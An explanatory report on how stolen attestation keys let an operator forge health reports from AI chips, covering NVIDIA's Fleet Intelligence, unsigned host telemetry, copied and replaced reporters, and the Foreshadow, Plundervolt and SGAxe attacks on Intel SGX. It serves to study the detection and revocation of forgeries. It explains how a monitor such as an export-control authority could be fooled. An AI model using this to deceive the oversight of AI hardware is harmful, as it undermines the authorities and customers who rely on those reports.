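# Forged health reports from AI chips after their signing keys are stolen

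## How an AI chip reports its health, and what a stolen key changes

Attestation is a signed statement by which hardware proves to a remote party what it is and what software or firmware it runs. The chips that train and run artificial intelligence, mostly graphics processors (GPUs) in data centres, can produce such statements. Attestation matters to anyone who needs to check a chip's condition remotely, such as a customer who rents the chip, an owner with machines in several countries, or an authority that wants to be sure the chip still runs approved firmware. The chip signs the statement with its attestation key, a private key inside the chip. The verifier, the party or service that checks the statement, relies on that key being secret.

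If someone extracts that key, they can sign reports about a chip that runs altered firmware, has been moved to another building, or has been taken apart, and every cryptographic check will pass. Researchers forged attestations from Intel processors this way in 2018, and again in 2025 on fully updated servers. A monitor can then detect forged reports only by checking how many arrive, when, from where, and whether they fit what else the monitor knows about the machine. How soon these checks could reveal a forgery depends first on what the reports contain.

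NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, offers a health-reporting service called Fleet Intelligence, which data-centre operators use to monitor their own GPUs. It became generally available in May 2026 (Converge Digest, 2026). The operator installs a small program, the agent, on each server. The agent collects readings from the GPUs and the rest of the machine and streams them to NVIDIA's cloud, where the operator sees them on a dashboard. When NVIDIA announced the project in December 2025, it described the software as optional and read-only, and said that its GPUs have no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

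Operators run NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence to find failing parts, so they have no reason to fool the dashboard. NVIDIA did not build it to police them. But it is a working, well-documented channel between AI chips and a remote monitor, and it shows where an operator could forge reports if the monitor were someone the operator wanted to deceive, such as an export-control authority.

### From nonce to verdict

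A signer makes a digital signature with a private key, and a verifier checks it with the matching public key, which cannot produce signatures. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular device. Certificates form a chain in which an authority signs the device's certificate, a higher authority signs that authority's certificate, and so on up to a root that the verifier already trusts. For NVIDIA's GPUs, the root belongs to NVIDIA.

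NVIDIA publishes few details about how its chips hold their keys, so part of the account here is reconstructed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, studied the H100, a GPU of NVIDIA's Hopper generation, by intercepting traffic between NVIDIA's software and the chip and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents. They describe a Device Identity Key that NVIDIA burns into the chip's fuses during manufacture. Each GPU has a different key, which nobody can change afterwards and only one security processor on the chip can access. The chip derives its attestation key from a hierarchy of identities embedded in the silicon.

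A check then runs as follows.

1. The verifier draws a nonce, a fresh random number for one use only, and sends it to the server that houses the GPU. NVIDIA's verification service expects 64 hexadecimal characters, according to NVIDIA's *Attest GPU V3*. That is 256 random bits, far too many to guess.
2. Software on the server passes the nonce to the GPU through the driver, the program with which the operating system controls the chip.
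3. The GPU gathers its measurements. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the code or firmware that a device has loaded: a short fingerprint that comes out differently if even one bit of the code differs.
4. The GPU signs the measurements and the nonce together with its attestation key.
5. The server sends the signed report and the GPU's certificate chain to the verifier, which checks both.

A developer's post on NVIDIA's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, lists the steps in much the same order.

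Fleet Intelligence uses the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) as its verifier. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what NRAS tests and returns for each GPU, and a handful of its entries matter for forgery. NRAS compares the nonce in the report with the nonce in the request, checks the signature, and follows the certificate chain to NVIDIA's root. It also checks over the network whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in the chain. (Revoking a key or certificate means declaring it invalid, so that verifiers reject what it signs.) This query has its own nonce, so nobody can pass off an old "good" response as a new one. Finally, NRAS compares the measurements with their expected values, which NVIDIA produces as part of each build of the GPU's boot firmware (the vBIOS) and stores in files named Reference Integrity Manifests. NRAS then returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence.

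Intel's attestation service forwards GPU evidence to NRAS. Intel (2026) publishes a sample result for two GPUs from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. Each entry has its own device identifier, but both contain the same nonce because one request can cover up to eight GPUs. The certificates for the reference values expire in 2027. The GPUs' own certificate chains expire on 31 December 9999, so in practice only revocation can end the validity of a GPU's certificate.

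A pass proves that a report is fresh only if someone the verifier trusts chose the nonce. In one mode of Intel's service, which covers the GPU but not the surrounding machine, client software on the operator's side generates the nonce, so the operator could in principle present an old report as new. Fleet Intelligence seems to avoid this. NVIDIA's *Usage* explains that when the operator enrols a server, the agent stores the address of a nonce service on NVIDIA's side.

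A failed attestation does not always mean tampering. NVIDIA warns owners of Hopper GPUs about a legitimate repair that permanently switches off faulty memory channels. The repair changes the measurements, which can make a healthy, genuine GPU fail attestation under older driver versions. A forger who signed the expected values with a stolen key would pass.

### What the GPU signs and what only the host reports

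Most of what Fleet Intelligence transmits is telemetry: power draw, temperature, load, memory errors, and the state of the links between GPUs. By default, the agent exports telemetry every minute and runs an attestation every 24 hours, according to NVIDIA's *Configuration*. The operator can also request an integrity check on demand, shorten the attestation interval to as little as five minutes, lengthen it, switch attestation off, or leave metrics and events out of the exports.

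Almost everything the monitor learns in a day thus comes from telemetry, so it matters who signs it. The agent's code is public, and pkg.go.dev's *collector* (2026), a reference page for version 1.2.1 of the agent, shows that each export has separate fields for machine information, metrics, events, component data and attestation data. pkg.go.dev's *attestation* (2026) shows that the attestation field holds each GPU's signed evidence, its certificate, the nonce, the chip's architecture and some version numbers. Neither this field nor NVIDIA's list of the claims that NRAS returns after examining the evidence includes power, temperature or load. The GPU therefore signs its measurements and the nonce, but not the telemetry sent in the same bundle.

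The telemetry's route before export supports the same conclusion. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, the agent reads GPU data through NVIDIA's management software on the host (the server containing the GPU), reads processor, disk and network data from the operating system, and packages it all for sending. To send the data, the agent authenticates with a login token, which it received at enrolment in exchange for a token belonging to the customer's account. The login token ties the data to a customer but does not establish which chip, if any, the readings came from.

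Anyone who controls the server can therefore falsify the telemetry without the attestation key. They can also falsify most of what the dashboard displays about identity and location. The machine ID comes from a file in the operating system, according to pkg.go.dev's *machineinfo* (2026), and the hostname also comes from the host. The operator gives the agent the "compute zone", a label for the physical or cloud location of a group of servers. Since version 1.4.2 of the service, users can no longer assign it from the web interface, according to NVIDIA's *Inventory*. The signed data has never included location, so even an honest attestation doesn't show where the GPU is.

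Two features in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes are not exceptions, though they might look like it. Since version 1.4, the agent has sent a dedicated heartbeat at every export, which proves that the agent is running but provides no information about the GPU. Since version 1.5, an operator can also request an inventory report as a PDF with NVIDIA's digital signature. The signature protects the document from later changes, but it doesn't make the readings inside more trustworthy, because NVIDIA relied on the host to report them.

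For some generations of chip, Fleet Intelligence relies entirely on what the host reports. At general availability it supported Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, and version 1.4 added the older Ampere and Ada Lovelace. NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* specifies that attestation works only on Blackwell and newer GPUs, and only when the GPU is not in confidential-computing mode, which encrypts traffic between the GPU and a protected virtual machine. The H100, a Hopper GPU, can attest, and Intel's service accepts its reports. But Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper GPUs without attestation, so an operator would not need a stolen key to deceive it about one.

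### What each check still proves after the theft

A forger needs the key only when the monitor insists on attestation. NVIDIA's design assumes that the key stays in the chip. Gu and colleagues' threat model includes an adversary who controls the host's operating system, rewrites the GPU's firmware and pulls GPUs out of their slots. It excludes physical attacks that open the chip's package to probe the silicon, which the researchers consider difficult and likely to ruin the chip.

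| Check | What a pass proves while only the chip holds the key | What a pass proves after the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | The chip signed after the verifier issued the nonce | Some holder of the key signed after the verifier issued the nonce |
| Signature | The chip signed this content, and nobody has altered it since | Some holder of the key signed this content, and nobody has altered it since |
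| Certificate chain | NVIDIA made the chip that signed | NVIDIA made the chip from which the key came |
| Revocation status | NVIDIA has not revoked the certificate | The same, which now means only that news of the theft has not reached NVIDIA or that NVIDIA has not yet acted |
| Measurements | The chip loaded the expected firmware | The signer knew the expected values |
| Device identifier | This particular chip produced the report | The signer has this particular chip's key |

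As the right-hand column shows, some protections remain after a key is stolen. Because every check uses a new nonce, the forger cannot prepare a year's reports in advance and needs access to the key whenever the verifier requests a report. Each GPU also has its own identity key, so forging reports for a thousand GPUs takes a thousand keys, unless the thief obtains a key further up the certificate chain. But the monitor can no longer tell which device produced a report or what state that device was in, which are the two things it wanted to learn.

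Once a forger holds the attestation key, stricter checks on a single report cannot separate forged reports from genuine ones. Write a report as $r = (n, m, d)$, where $n$ is the nonce, $m$ the measurements and $d$ the device identifier, and write its signature as $\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(k, r)$, where $k$ is the attestation key. The verifier computes some function $V(r, \sigma, c)$, where $c$ stands for the certificates, the revocation status and the reference values, and accepts the report if the result is 1. None of these inputs identifies who ran $\mathrm{Sign}$. For any choice of $V$, if the genuine chip could produce a report that $V$ would accept, a forger who holds $k$ can produce one with the same contents, and $V$ must accept that too. The verifier therefore has to compare reports with one another or with something the forger does not control.

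Signing the telemetry would therefore solve only part of the problem. If NVIDIA changed its GPUs so that the signature also covered power and temperature, an operator who controlled only the host could no longer forge those readings, but an operator with the key could still forge and sign them.

### Copied identity and replaced reporter

What a comparison between reports can turn up depends on what has become of the genuine chip.

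A copied identity is one that a thief uses to sign reports with a stolen key while the genuine chip keeps sending its own. Suppose a GPU in an Ohio data centre sends its attestation every morning. A thief with a copy of its key sets up a server in another country and advertises it to customers as a machine with a genuine, untampered GPU. A verifier that receives reports from both places will see two valid attestations a day under one device identifier, from two networks and quite possibly with different driver versions. Neither report is suspicious on its own, so the verifier has to compare them to notice the problem.

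However, the verifier has to receive both reports. Intel's service can use a local verifier, which fetches reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA but examines the evidence itself instead of submitting it to NRAS. If the thief's customers check their reports locally while the Ohio data centre uses NRAS, no single party has both reports.

In a replaced reporter, someone keeps the genuine chip silent, and only the holder of its stolen key reports. For example, an operator moves a monitored GPU to an undeclared site and leaves behind a cheap server with the key on it. The server returns a valid attestation every morning, so the verifier still sees one report a day under that device identifier, from the usual network and with the usual firmware versions. The server can also send believable temperatures every minute, because nothing on the GPU has to sign them. Cryptographers have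 devised protocols that expose a stolen key by revealing its second user, but they don't work here because only the server uses the key, which leaves no second report to compare.

The two situations also require different attackers. An outsider who impersonates a trusted chip cannot stop the genuine chip from reporting, so the result is a copied identity. Replacing the reporter requires control over the genuine chip, and whoever has that control is normally the operator.

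Even a plain duplicate can come from a software bug rather than theft. Version 1.3 of Fleet Intelligence fixed a bug that had caused duplicate serial numbers to appear in the inventory for GB200 GPUs, a Blackwell product. Nobody had stolen anything, and the serial numbers were part of the inventory data, which NVIDIA keeps separate from the attestation result. A monitor that treated every duplicate as theft would have raised a false alarm.

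### From theft to revocation

Revocation is the remedy for a stolen key, and it works only after someone has noticed the theft. In 1999 Just and van Oorschot, in *Addressing the Problem of Undetected Signature Key Compromise*, remarked that the open literature had, to their knowledge, not even considered the forgeries that take place before anyone notices. They divided the life of a compromised key into six moments:

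- $t_0$: the thief obtains the key.
- $t_1$: someone first suspects it.
- $t_2$: the key's owner reports the theft.
- $t_3$: the certification authority, which issued the certificate, receives the report.
- $t_4$: the authority publishes the revocation.
- $t_5$: verifiers receive the notice, some of them later than others.

The moments occur in the order $t_0 \le t_1 < t_2 \le t_3 < t_4 \le t_5$, and the undetected period runs from $t_0$ to $t_1$.

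For a GPU, the later intervals can be short. NRAS checks for revocation at every attestation, so with one attestation a day, the first rejected report arrives within about a day of $t_4$. An authority can also commit to publishing revocations quickly, and Just and van Oorschot give the example of a rule that allows 12 hours. No rule can limit how long the theft goes undetected. In the worst case, they write, nobody ever detects it, and the forger can keep signing at least until the certificate expires. Expiry sets no practical limit when the certificate runs to the year 9999.

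Their account also assumes an honest owner who is harmed by the theft and will report it. They note that someone who keeps a key in a hardware token will notice if the token goes missing. But copying a GPU's key leaves the chip in its slot, so its owner may notice nothing. If the operator is the thief, the steps from $t_1$ to $t_3$ do not happen on their own, and the verifier must be the first to suspect a theft, based on the reports it receives.

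Revocation also does not settle which earlier reports to trust. Every report signed after the theft at $t_0$ is worthless as evidence, but the verifier usually knows when suspicion arose, not when the theft happened. Timestamps show whether a report came before the revocation, but not whether it came before the theft. Just and van Oorschot point out that this uncertainty also helps dishonest owners, who can disown a genuine signature by claiming that somebody stole the key. An operator whose GPU attested to unapproved firmware in March could claim in April that the key had been stolen in February, and the record of the revocation might be the only evidence anyone has.

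## Foreshadow, 2018: forged quotes that Intel's own service accepted

NVIDIA's attestations include an identifier for each chip, which could let a monitor notice a copied identity. Intel deliberately left such an identifier out of its processors' attestations to protect their owners' privacy. In 2018, researchers stole a key from one of these processors, and Intel's own verifier accepted the attestations they forged with it.

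### Enclaves, quotes and the service that checked them

Intel Software Guard Extensions (SGX) is a set of processor instructions for running a program inside an enclave, a region of memory that the processor shields from the rest of the computer, including its operating system. Enclaves are meant for people whose code or data is on a machine someone else controls. *CacheQuote*, by Dall, De Micheli and colleagues, gives the example of the messaging service Signal, which used an enclave to let people look up which of their contacts had accounts without revealing the results to whoever ran the servers.

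Users of such a service need evidence that they are talking to a real enclave and not to ordinary software imitating one. SGX supplied this evidence in four steps.

1. When the enclave starts, the processor computes a measurement of the enclave's initial code and data.
2. The enclave proves this measurement to the quoting enclave, a program that Intel wrote and that runs on the same processor.
3. The quoting enclave signs the measurement with the machine's attestation key. The result is a quote, the signed attestation message that an Intel processor produces for a remote verifier.
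4. The remote party, which Intel calls the service provider, forwards the quote to the Intel Attestation Service, a web service that checks it and returns a signed verdict.

In 2018, nobody could check an SGX quote without this service, which Intel planned to close on 2 April 2025. Swami (2017) explains in *Intel SGX Remote Attestation is not sufficient* that the quoting enclave encrypted its signatures so that only Intel could read them. Intel therefore received every quote that anyone wanted checked. This made forged quotes easier to detect than forged GPU reports, which customers can check locally.

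Intel's verdict covers only the platform. According to a later version of Intel's specification, the service checks that the signature is valid, that Intel has not revoked the key, and that the machine has current security patches. The service provider has to compare the measurement, which identifies the running program, with the value it expects. The provider's only reason to believe the measurement is Intel's verdict.

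### The counterfeit quotes

Foreshadow was a flaw in Intel's processors that exposed the contents of SGX enclaves, including the attestation key in the quoting enclave. In *Foreshadow*, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018) describe using the stolen key to sign quotes for code they ran outside SGX, under their complete control. The quotes convinced a remote party that this code was a genuine enclave. Intel's Attestation Service accepted the forged quotes, according to Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2019) in *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow*.

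The forged quotes were signed with a stolen key, so it was predictable that their signatures would verify. Submitting them to Intel's service also tested whether Intel had any other check that would catch a forgery. The service accepted them, so if Intel had such a check, it did not stop these quotes.

Someone who holds the key can sign any measurement, so a fake enclave can pose as any program the other side expects. Van Bulck and colleagues explain that a user might hand the private key of a cryptocurrency account to what looks like a protected wallet. A forger could also invent the results of a remote computation, or sit between a real enclave and its users and read or change all the traffic between them. An authority that relied on SGX to confirm that a machine ran approved software would have been just as exposed, since the operator could have answered from a computer with no enclave.

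### One public key for many processors

Up to this point, a stolen SGX key resembles a stolen GPU key, but SGX uses a different signature scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), which Brickell and Li designed at Intel. In *Enhanced Privacy ID* (2009), they first consider the obvious alternative of giving each device its own certificate, as NVIDIA does, but object that a certificate identifies the device, so verifiers can trace what it does. In one of their examples, a restaurant checks a driver's licence with a chip in it. The restaurant should be able to confirm that a guest is old enough to drink without being able to recognise the same licence the next evening.

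EPID is a group signature scheme. The issuer, Intel, sets up a group of processors with a single public key. Each processor has its own private key, and the group's public key verifies signatures from all of them. A valid signature proves that some member of the group signed, without revealing which. Intel's *A Cost-Effective Foundation for End-to-End IoT Security* reports more than 2.5 billion EPID credentials issued since 2008, across several kinds of device.

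In outline, the scheme works as follows. Each processor chooses a secret number $f$. Intel certifies $f$ without seeing it, and $f$ together with Intel's certification makes up the attestation key. To sign a quote, the processor picks a value $B$, the base, and computes

$$K = B^f$$

in a mathematical group where nobody can feasibly work back from $B$ and $K$ to $f$. It includes both values in the signature, along with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement here is that the signer has Intel's certification for some secret number, and that the same number turns $B$ into $K$.

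In the unlinkable mode, the processor picks a new random $B$ for every signature. Suppose a verifier has two quotes, one containing $(B_1, K_1)$ and the other $(B_2, K_2)$. They come from the same key if a single $f$ satisfies both $K_1 = B_1^f$ and $K_2 = B_2^f$. Under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is standard in cryptography, no verifier can feasibly find out whether such an $f$ exists.

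This is why a single theft was enough. Imagine a thief who has the secret $f_1$ of one processor and sets up 1,000 fake machines, each of which sends one quote. The quotes contain the pairs

$$(B_1, B_1^{f_1}),\ (B_2, B_2^{f_1}),\ \ldots,\ (B_{1000}, B_{1000}^{f_1}).$$

A thousand honest machines, each with its own secret, would instead send

$$(B_1, B_1^{f_1}),\ (B_2, B_2^{f_2}),\ \ldots,\ (B_{1000}, B_{1000}^{f_{1000}}).$$

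To the verifier, both look like lists of 1,000 unrelated pairs, each with a valid proof. The thief can add another fake machine just by running some software, whereas every fake GPU would need its own key. Van Bulck and colleagues conclude that a single leaked key endangers the whole SGX ecosystem until Intel revokes that key. In the summary of their 2018 paper, they write that the extracted keys affect millions of devices.

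The same mathematics hides a copied identity, because nothing in the thief's quotes or the genuine processor's reveals that they share a key.

Intel could still count quotes by processor group or by service provider, because each quote includes the processor's group and the provider that requested it. If one provider's total tripled in a week, the cause could be a forger running many fake machines or the provider's app becoming popular. The provider could also check the network addresses of the machines that connected to it, but a thousand addresses in one data centre could belong to a forger or to an honest customer with a thousand servers.

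### What Intel had to know before it could act

Brickell and Li expected that attackers would occasionally extract a key. EPID, as Intel used it in SGX, included several remedies, but each required information that the quotes alone did not contain.

**Revocation by private key** works only if Intel has the stolen key itself, for instance because the thief has published it, so it doesn't help against a thief who keeps the key secret. Intel puts the secret $f'$ on a list and checks whether each incoming quote satisfies $K = B^{f'}$. If it does, the quote was signed with the stolen key and the service rejects it. The same check works on old quotes, since they contain their own $B$ and $K$. If Intel had kept them, it could have picked out every quote ever signed with the stolen key. That would have given it a record of one chip's quotes, which the scheme otherwise withholds, though the record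 would mix the thief's quotes with those of the genuine processor.

**Revocation by signature** doesn't require a copy of the stolen signing key, but someone has to establish that a particular quote was signed with it. In an example from Brickell and Li, a media company sends a decryption key for its films to any device that attests successfully. If that decryption key later turns up in piracy software, the company looks up the transaction in which it sent the key, finds the EPID signature, and asks the issuer to revoke the signer. The suspicion arises outside the attestation system, when something valuable obtained with the forged attestation is misused. A monitor that only collects health reports gives out nothing that could later be misused, so it would have to find evidence some other way.

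Once Intel has a signature made with the stolen key, it publishes the pair $(B', K')$ from that signature. Every processor in the group must then also provide a zero-knowledge proof that its own secret does not turn $B'$ into $K'$. The thief can't produce this proof with the stolen key, so one published pair is enough to block the key.

In practice the list can have many more entries than there are stolen keys. As Swami points out, a forger can keep signing until Intel responds, and Intel has to list every suspect signature because it can't tell which ones came from the same key. Each entry slows down signing for every member of the group, including honest machines. To keep the list short, Intel first checks each suspect signature against the private keys it has already revoked, and leaves it out if one of those keys made it.

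**Group revocation** requires only a reason to distrust the group. Intel need not identify a stolen key or a forged quote, but honest processors in the group lose their trusted status along with the thief's. The service can also return a milder status for groups that are out of date. Intel defines this status as a valid signature from a machine that lacks current security updates, and lets the service provider decide whether to trust the quote. Group-level measures suited Foreshadow because any unpatched machine might have had its key stolen, and nobody could tell which ones had. In their conference slides, the researchers name TCB recovery, Intel's procedure for patching a broken platform and issuing it new keys, as the way to restore trust.

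Of the four remedies, only **linkable quotes** can raise suspicion. For these quotes, the processor computes $B = \mathrm{Hash}(\text{name})$ from a fixed name that belongs to the service provider. It therefore produces the same $K$ every time it attests to that provider, which serves as its pseudonym there. Intel's service returns the pseudonym with its verdict, and two quotes with the same pseudonym came from the same private key. The thousand fake machines in the example above would all have the same pseudonym.

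A provider has to choose this mode in advance. It registers for either linkable or unlinkable quotes, and the service rejects quotes of the other kind. The provider cannot later sort unlinkable quotes by machine. It also has to know how often each machine should attest, because a repeated pseudonym is normal for a machine that attests every morning. If each machine should send exactly one quote a day, two machines sharing a key would produce two quotes under one pseudonym on the first day they both reported. If machines may attest whenever they restart, the provider has to tolerate some repetition, and a forger who sends only a few fake quotes can go unnoticed.

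Pseudonyms also can't be used to link quotes across providers. If a thief uses the stolen key once with each of 500 providers, each provider sees one new pseudonym and nothing unusual. Intel checks all 500 quotes but can't link them either, because each has a different $B$. Linkability also doesn't help against a replaced reporter, because the provider sees one pseudonym at the usual rate.

Brickell and Li add that the issuer can probably never revoke a key that an attacker extracts but never uses. They point out that such a theft does not damage the attestation scheme. But the key remains valid, and the thief may not forge a quote with it until long after the theft.

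### Privacy for owners and cover for forgers

Intel accepted these limits for the sake of privacy. It explains in the introduction to a later system that it built its attestation service on EPID to protect the user. Brickell and Li treated unlinkability as optional. They recommended linkable proofs where a member might abuse its anonymity, such as an attacker who uses one extracted key to obtain many keys from the same server. The designers understood the conflict between privacy and preventing abuse nine years before Foreshadow, and they left the choice to each verifier.

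What Intel could have counted depends on how anonymous the quotes were, which is disputed. In Intel's specification, the name behind $B$ is 256 bits long. The first 128 bits always identify the service provider, and if the other 128 change at random, so do $B$ and $K$. The fixed half lets Intel sort quotes by provider, which reduces the provider's privacy, but it does not identify a chip. Swami concludes from the fixed half that SGX never produced unlinkable signatures, which seems too strong.

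Swami also observed that when a processor first obtains its EPID key, it uploads an encrypted backup to Intel. Decrypting the backup requires two root keys from inside the processor. Intel keeps one and says it does not keep the other. Swami found no way to confirm this and advised readers to assume that Intel knows every private key. If Intel did know them, it could test each quote against every processor's key, as it does for revoked keys, and count the quotes from each chip. This would let Intel notice a copied identity, but it would also let Intel track the owner of every laptop.

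Dall and colleagues discovered a leak in Intel's implementation of EPID that exposed part of a processor's long-term secret. An attestation provider that also had access to the machine could use the leak to link the machine's quotes to one another. They told Intel in January 2018, and the leak was listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The ability to link quotes would be useful to a monitor looking for stolen keys, but the security profession treated it as a flaw that Intel should fix, because the system promised anonymity.

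The promise of anonymity matters less in a data centre than on a private laptop. Recognising a server in a rented rack reveals something about the company that runs it, but rarely much about any person. Intel's later attestation system for data centres gives each machine its own certificate, though researchers broke that system by other means in 2025. A monitor of AI chips would be unlikely to accept reports that it could not trace to a specific chip.

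### From the first report to the patches

Two teams found Foreshadow independently. According to Van Bulck and colleagues, researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium notified Intel on 3 January 2018. A second team, from the Technion in Israel, the University of Michigan, the University of Adelaide and the Australian research organisation Data61, reported the same flaw on 23 January. The two groups published together. Hackaday's *Foreshadow* (2018) covered the disclosure and Intel's security advisory on 14 August, and the researchers presented their paper at the USENIX Security conference the next day. Patches were already available for the wider family of flaws that Intel found while investigating the report, according to the American Technion Society's *Researchers Break Through Intel SGX* (2018). SGX is supposed to stay secure even when the operating system is hostile, so an operating system update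 could not have been enough. The fix for SGX had to include new microcode, the updatable code inside the processor.

Intel therefore knew of the flaw for 223 days before the public did. Intel and the flaw's discoverers took that long to prepare fixes and publish. The case gives no detection time, because the people who took the key reported it themselves. Foreshadow demonstrated that Intel's service would accept forged quotes, but nobody tested how long a forger who kept quiet could have continued, or whether Intel would eventually have noticed.

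Two teams found the same flaw within three weeks of each other, which makes it more plausible that a third found it and said nothing. Van Bulck and colleagues report no malicious use of Foreshadow on their 2018 website or in their 2019 article, but someone else may have forged quotes before the patches. They answered "Not likely" to the question of whether a victim could detect an attack. An attack leaves no traces in typical log files, and an attacker with full control of the machine could alter the logs anyway. Intel also had no way to count unlinkable quotes by chip, so the lack of a reported case is only weak evidence that there was none.

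## Plundervolt and SGAxe, 2019–2020: what a patch does to stolen keys

After Foreshadow, Intel relied on TCB recovery to restore trust in SGX by issuing new attestation keys to patched machines. It had to repeat the procedure after two more attacks, Plundervolt in December 2019 and SGAxe in June 2020. Only SGAxe produced forged quotes, although accounts of SGX's failures often say that both attacks did.

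### What Plundervolt did to attestation

In a Plundervolt attack, someone who controls a machine's operating system briefly lowers the processor's voltage, causing errors in calculations inside an enclave. *Plundervolt*, by Murdock, Oswald and colleagues, used these errors to make bug-free programs access the wrong memory and to recover cryptographic keys from test enclaves, though none was an attestation key.

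The paper does have a passage on attestation, which may have started the confusion. Murdock and colleagues disturbed the processor instruction that derives an enclave's keys from a master secret in the chip, and it returned wrong keys. They also disturbed the instruction that creates a local report, which an enclave uses to prove its measurement to Intel's quoting enclave, and the keyed checksums in the reports came out wrong.

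A wrong checksum is useless to a forger because the quoting enclave checks it before signing anything. In the paper's words, "the attestation will simply fail", and the remote verifier never receives a quote. The wrong keys are more worrying because they might reveal something about the master secret. Murdock and colleagues raised that possibility but left it to future work. They did not recover the master secret or an attestation key, or forge a quote.

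The security site defuse.ca likewise concludes that Plundervolt did not break remote attestation, but that a well-engineered version plausibly could have, since attestation relies on similar cryptography. Press coverage was easier to misread. Dark Reading's *With Plundervolt, an Intel Processor's Secure Enclave Is No Longer Secure* reported a claim that the attack "may affect" attestation but did not mention that nobody had forged anything.

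Plundervolt revealed a weakness in genuine quotes. A measurement identifies the program but does not show whether the processor runs it correctly. An operator could let an enclave attest normally and then cause errors in its computation. The verifier would receive wrong results despite having a genuine quote for the right program.

### SGAxe and the bot that signed quotes

The SGAxe researchers, van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues, did obtain an attestation key, by exploiting a flaw that leaked data from the processor's cache. According to their website, *CacheOut*, the machine was fully updated and Intel considered it trusted. They used the key to sign a quote of their own, submitted it to Intel's Attestation Service, and published a video of the service accepting it.

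Sources differ on when Intel fixed the underlying leak. The Hacker News (2020) reported that Intel had sent fixes to computer makers in January 2020. The conference slides *CacheOut and SGAxe*, by van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues, date the dedicated update to 20 June, eleven days after SGAxe was disclosed. If the slides are right, an owner could have installed every update available before then and still had a processor that leaked its key.

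The researchers also set up a Twitter bot that would sign any quote a user tweeted at it, so that people could pass attestation without owning an SGX machine. It signed more than 100 quotes within two hours. To limit abuse, they gave every quote the same value in the field that identifies an enclave's developer, so a service that checked this field would not have mistaken the bot's quotes for those of another company's enclave.

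According to the slides, the key remained trusted for a full month after the paper's release. The theft was easy to detect because the researchers had announced it, and anyone could get a sample forgery by tweeting at their bot. In principle, Intel needed only one sample to revoke the key by signature. The researchers attribute the delay to TCB recovery, which Intel could not rush because users first had to install updates. Revoking the bot's key would have stopped the bot, but not anyone who had used the same leak on another machine. In November 2025 Intel revoked the key behind a later bot, though a verifier with an old copy of the revocation list would still have accepted that bot's quotes.

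A thief who kept the theft secret would have been much harder to notice. Like Foreshadow, SGAxe leaves no traces in ordinary log files, and the researchers knew of no malicious use. On their website, they advise caution about "suspicious (but valid)" quotes, but a well-made forgery could look suspicious only because of how the sender used it.

The researchers' slides use Signal as an example. Signal protected users' backups with secrets that it stored in enclaves on several servers, which copied data to one another. Someone with access to Signal's network could use a forged quote to introduce a fake server and request a copy of all the data. The quote would pass verification, but Signal could notice the extra server or the request for the entire log. However, the researchers' scenario includes insiders, who might be the people responsible for spotting these signs.

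### How TCB recovery works

The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that has to work correctly for SGX to be secure, including the processor, its microcode and the quoting enclave. Intel makes a machine's keys depend on its patches, because an unpatched machine could otherwise send a remote verifier a false report that it has the latest ones. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on SGX by Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, describes much of the process.

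1. Intel writes new microcode and gives it to the manufacturers of computers and motherboards. They include it in an update to the BIOS, the firmware that starts a computer before its operating system loads.
2. The owner installs the update and restarts the machine. The BIOS loads the microcode and raises the machine's security version number before the processor derives its SGX keys. The processor can derive keys for its current version and earlier ones, but not for later ones.
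3. The machine proves to Intel that it is genuine and up to date, and receives a new attestation key that reflects this.
4. Intel changes the status that its service returns for quotes signed with the old keys.
5. The service provider that requested the quote sees the status and decides whether to accept the machine.

The order in step 2 matters because an operating system can load new microcode only after the processor has derived its keys. Intel warns that a machine updated this way can still receive an outdated status.

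Step 4 is also delayed. Under EPID, machines were anonymous and often outside the service provider's control, so Intel allowed a fixed grace period to avoid locking out many owners who had not had a chance to update.

Intel's service returned one of several statuses, and for problem machines it could also list the relevant security advisories.

| Status | What it means | What the verifier must decide |
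|---|---|---|
| OK, also called TRUSTED | The signature is valid and the machine has fixes for the flaws covered so far | Whether the enclave's measurement is the expected one |
| CONFIGURATION_NEEDED | The machine has a risky setting, such as software control of the voltage | Whether that setting endangers this use |
| SW_HARDENING_NEEDED | The enclave's own code needs extra protection | Whether the code has that protection, which Intel's service does not establish |
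| GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE | The signature is valid and Intel has not revoked the machine, but it lacks required updates | Whether to trust it anyway |

### Six months to a fix for Plundervolt

Murdock and colleagues reported Plundervolt to Intel on 7 June 2019. Intel (2019) credits two other teams with reporting the problem that August. One of them also supplied a working demonstration. Intel published its advisory and released updates on 10 December, 186 days after the first report.

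Issuing new keys took longer. In December 2019, Threatpost quoted Intel's plan to carry out the key recovery later in the first quarter of 2020. The advisory was last revised on 20 March 2020, 101 days after the attack became public, and it still describes the recovery as under way.

The BIOS update let owners disable software control of the voltage. Some had reason to keep the feature, since a slightly lower voltage saves power and reduces heat, and Intel did not remove it from every machine. The new microcode made the attestation keys depend on whether the feature was off when the machine started. Machines that started with it on received the status CONFIGURATION_NEEDED, and an operator could not get a better status by having software on the machine misreport the setting.

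VoltPillager (2021) caused similar errors through hardware attached to the link between the processor and its voltage regulator, so disabling software control of the voltage did not prevent it. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues list no microcode fix for the attack and class it as outside SGX's threat model. A machine could therefore have the approved setting and still be vulnerable to it.

### When a stolen key stops working

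Suppose a thief copies a machine's attestation key on 1 March. The flaw becomes public on 1 June, the owner installs the BIOS update on 1 July, and Intel changes the status of the old keys on 1 September.

The update on 1 July gives the owner's machine a new key, but until 1 September the thief can still sign quotes with a stolen copy of the old one and receive the status OK. The status depends on the key used to sign the quote, not on the computer that sent it, so even a fake machine with no Intel processor gets the status of the machine the key was stolen from.

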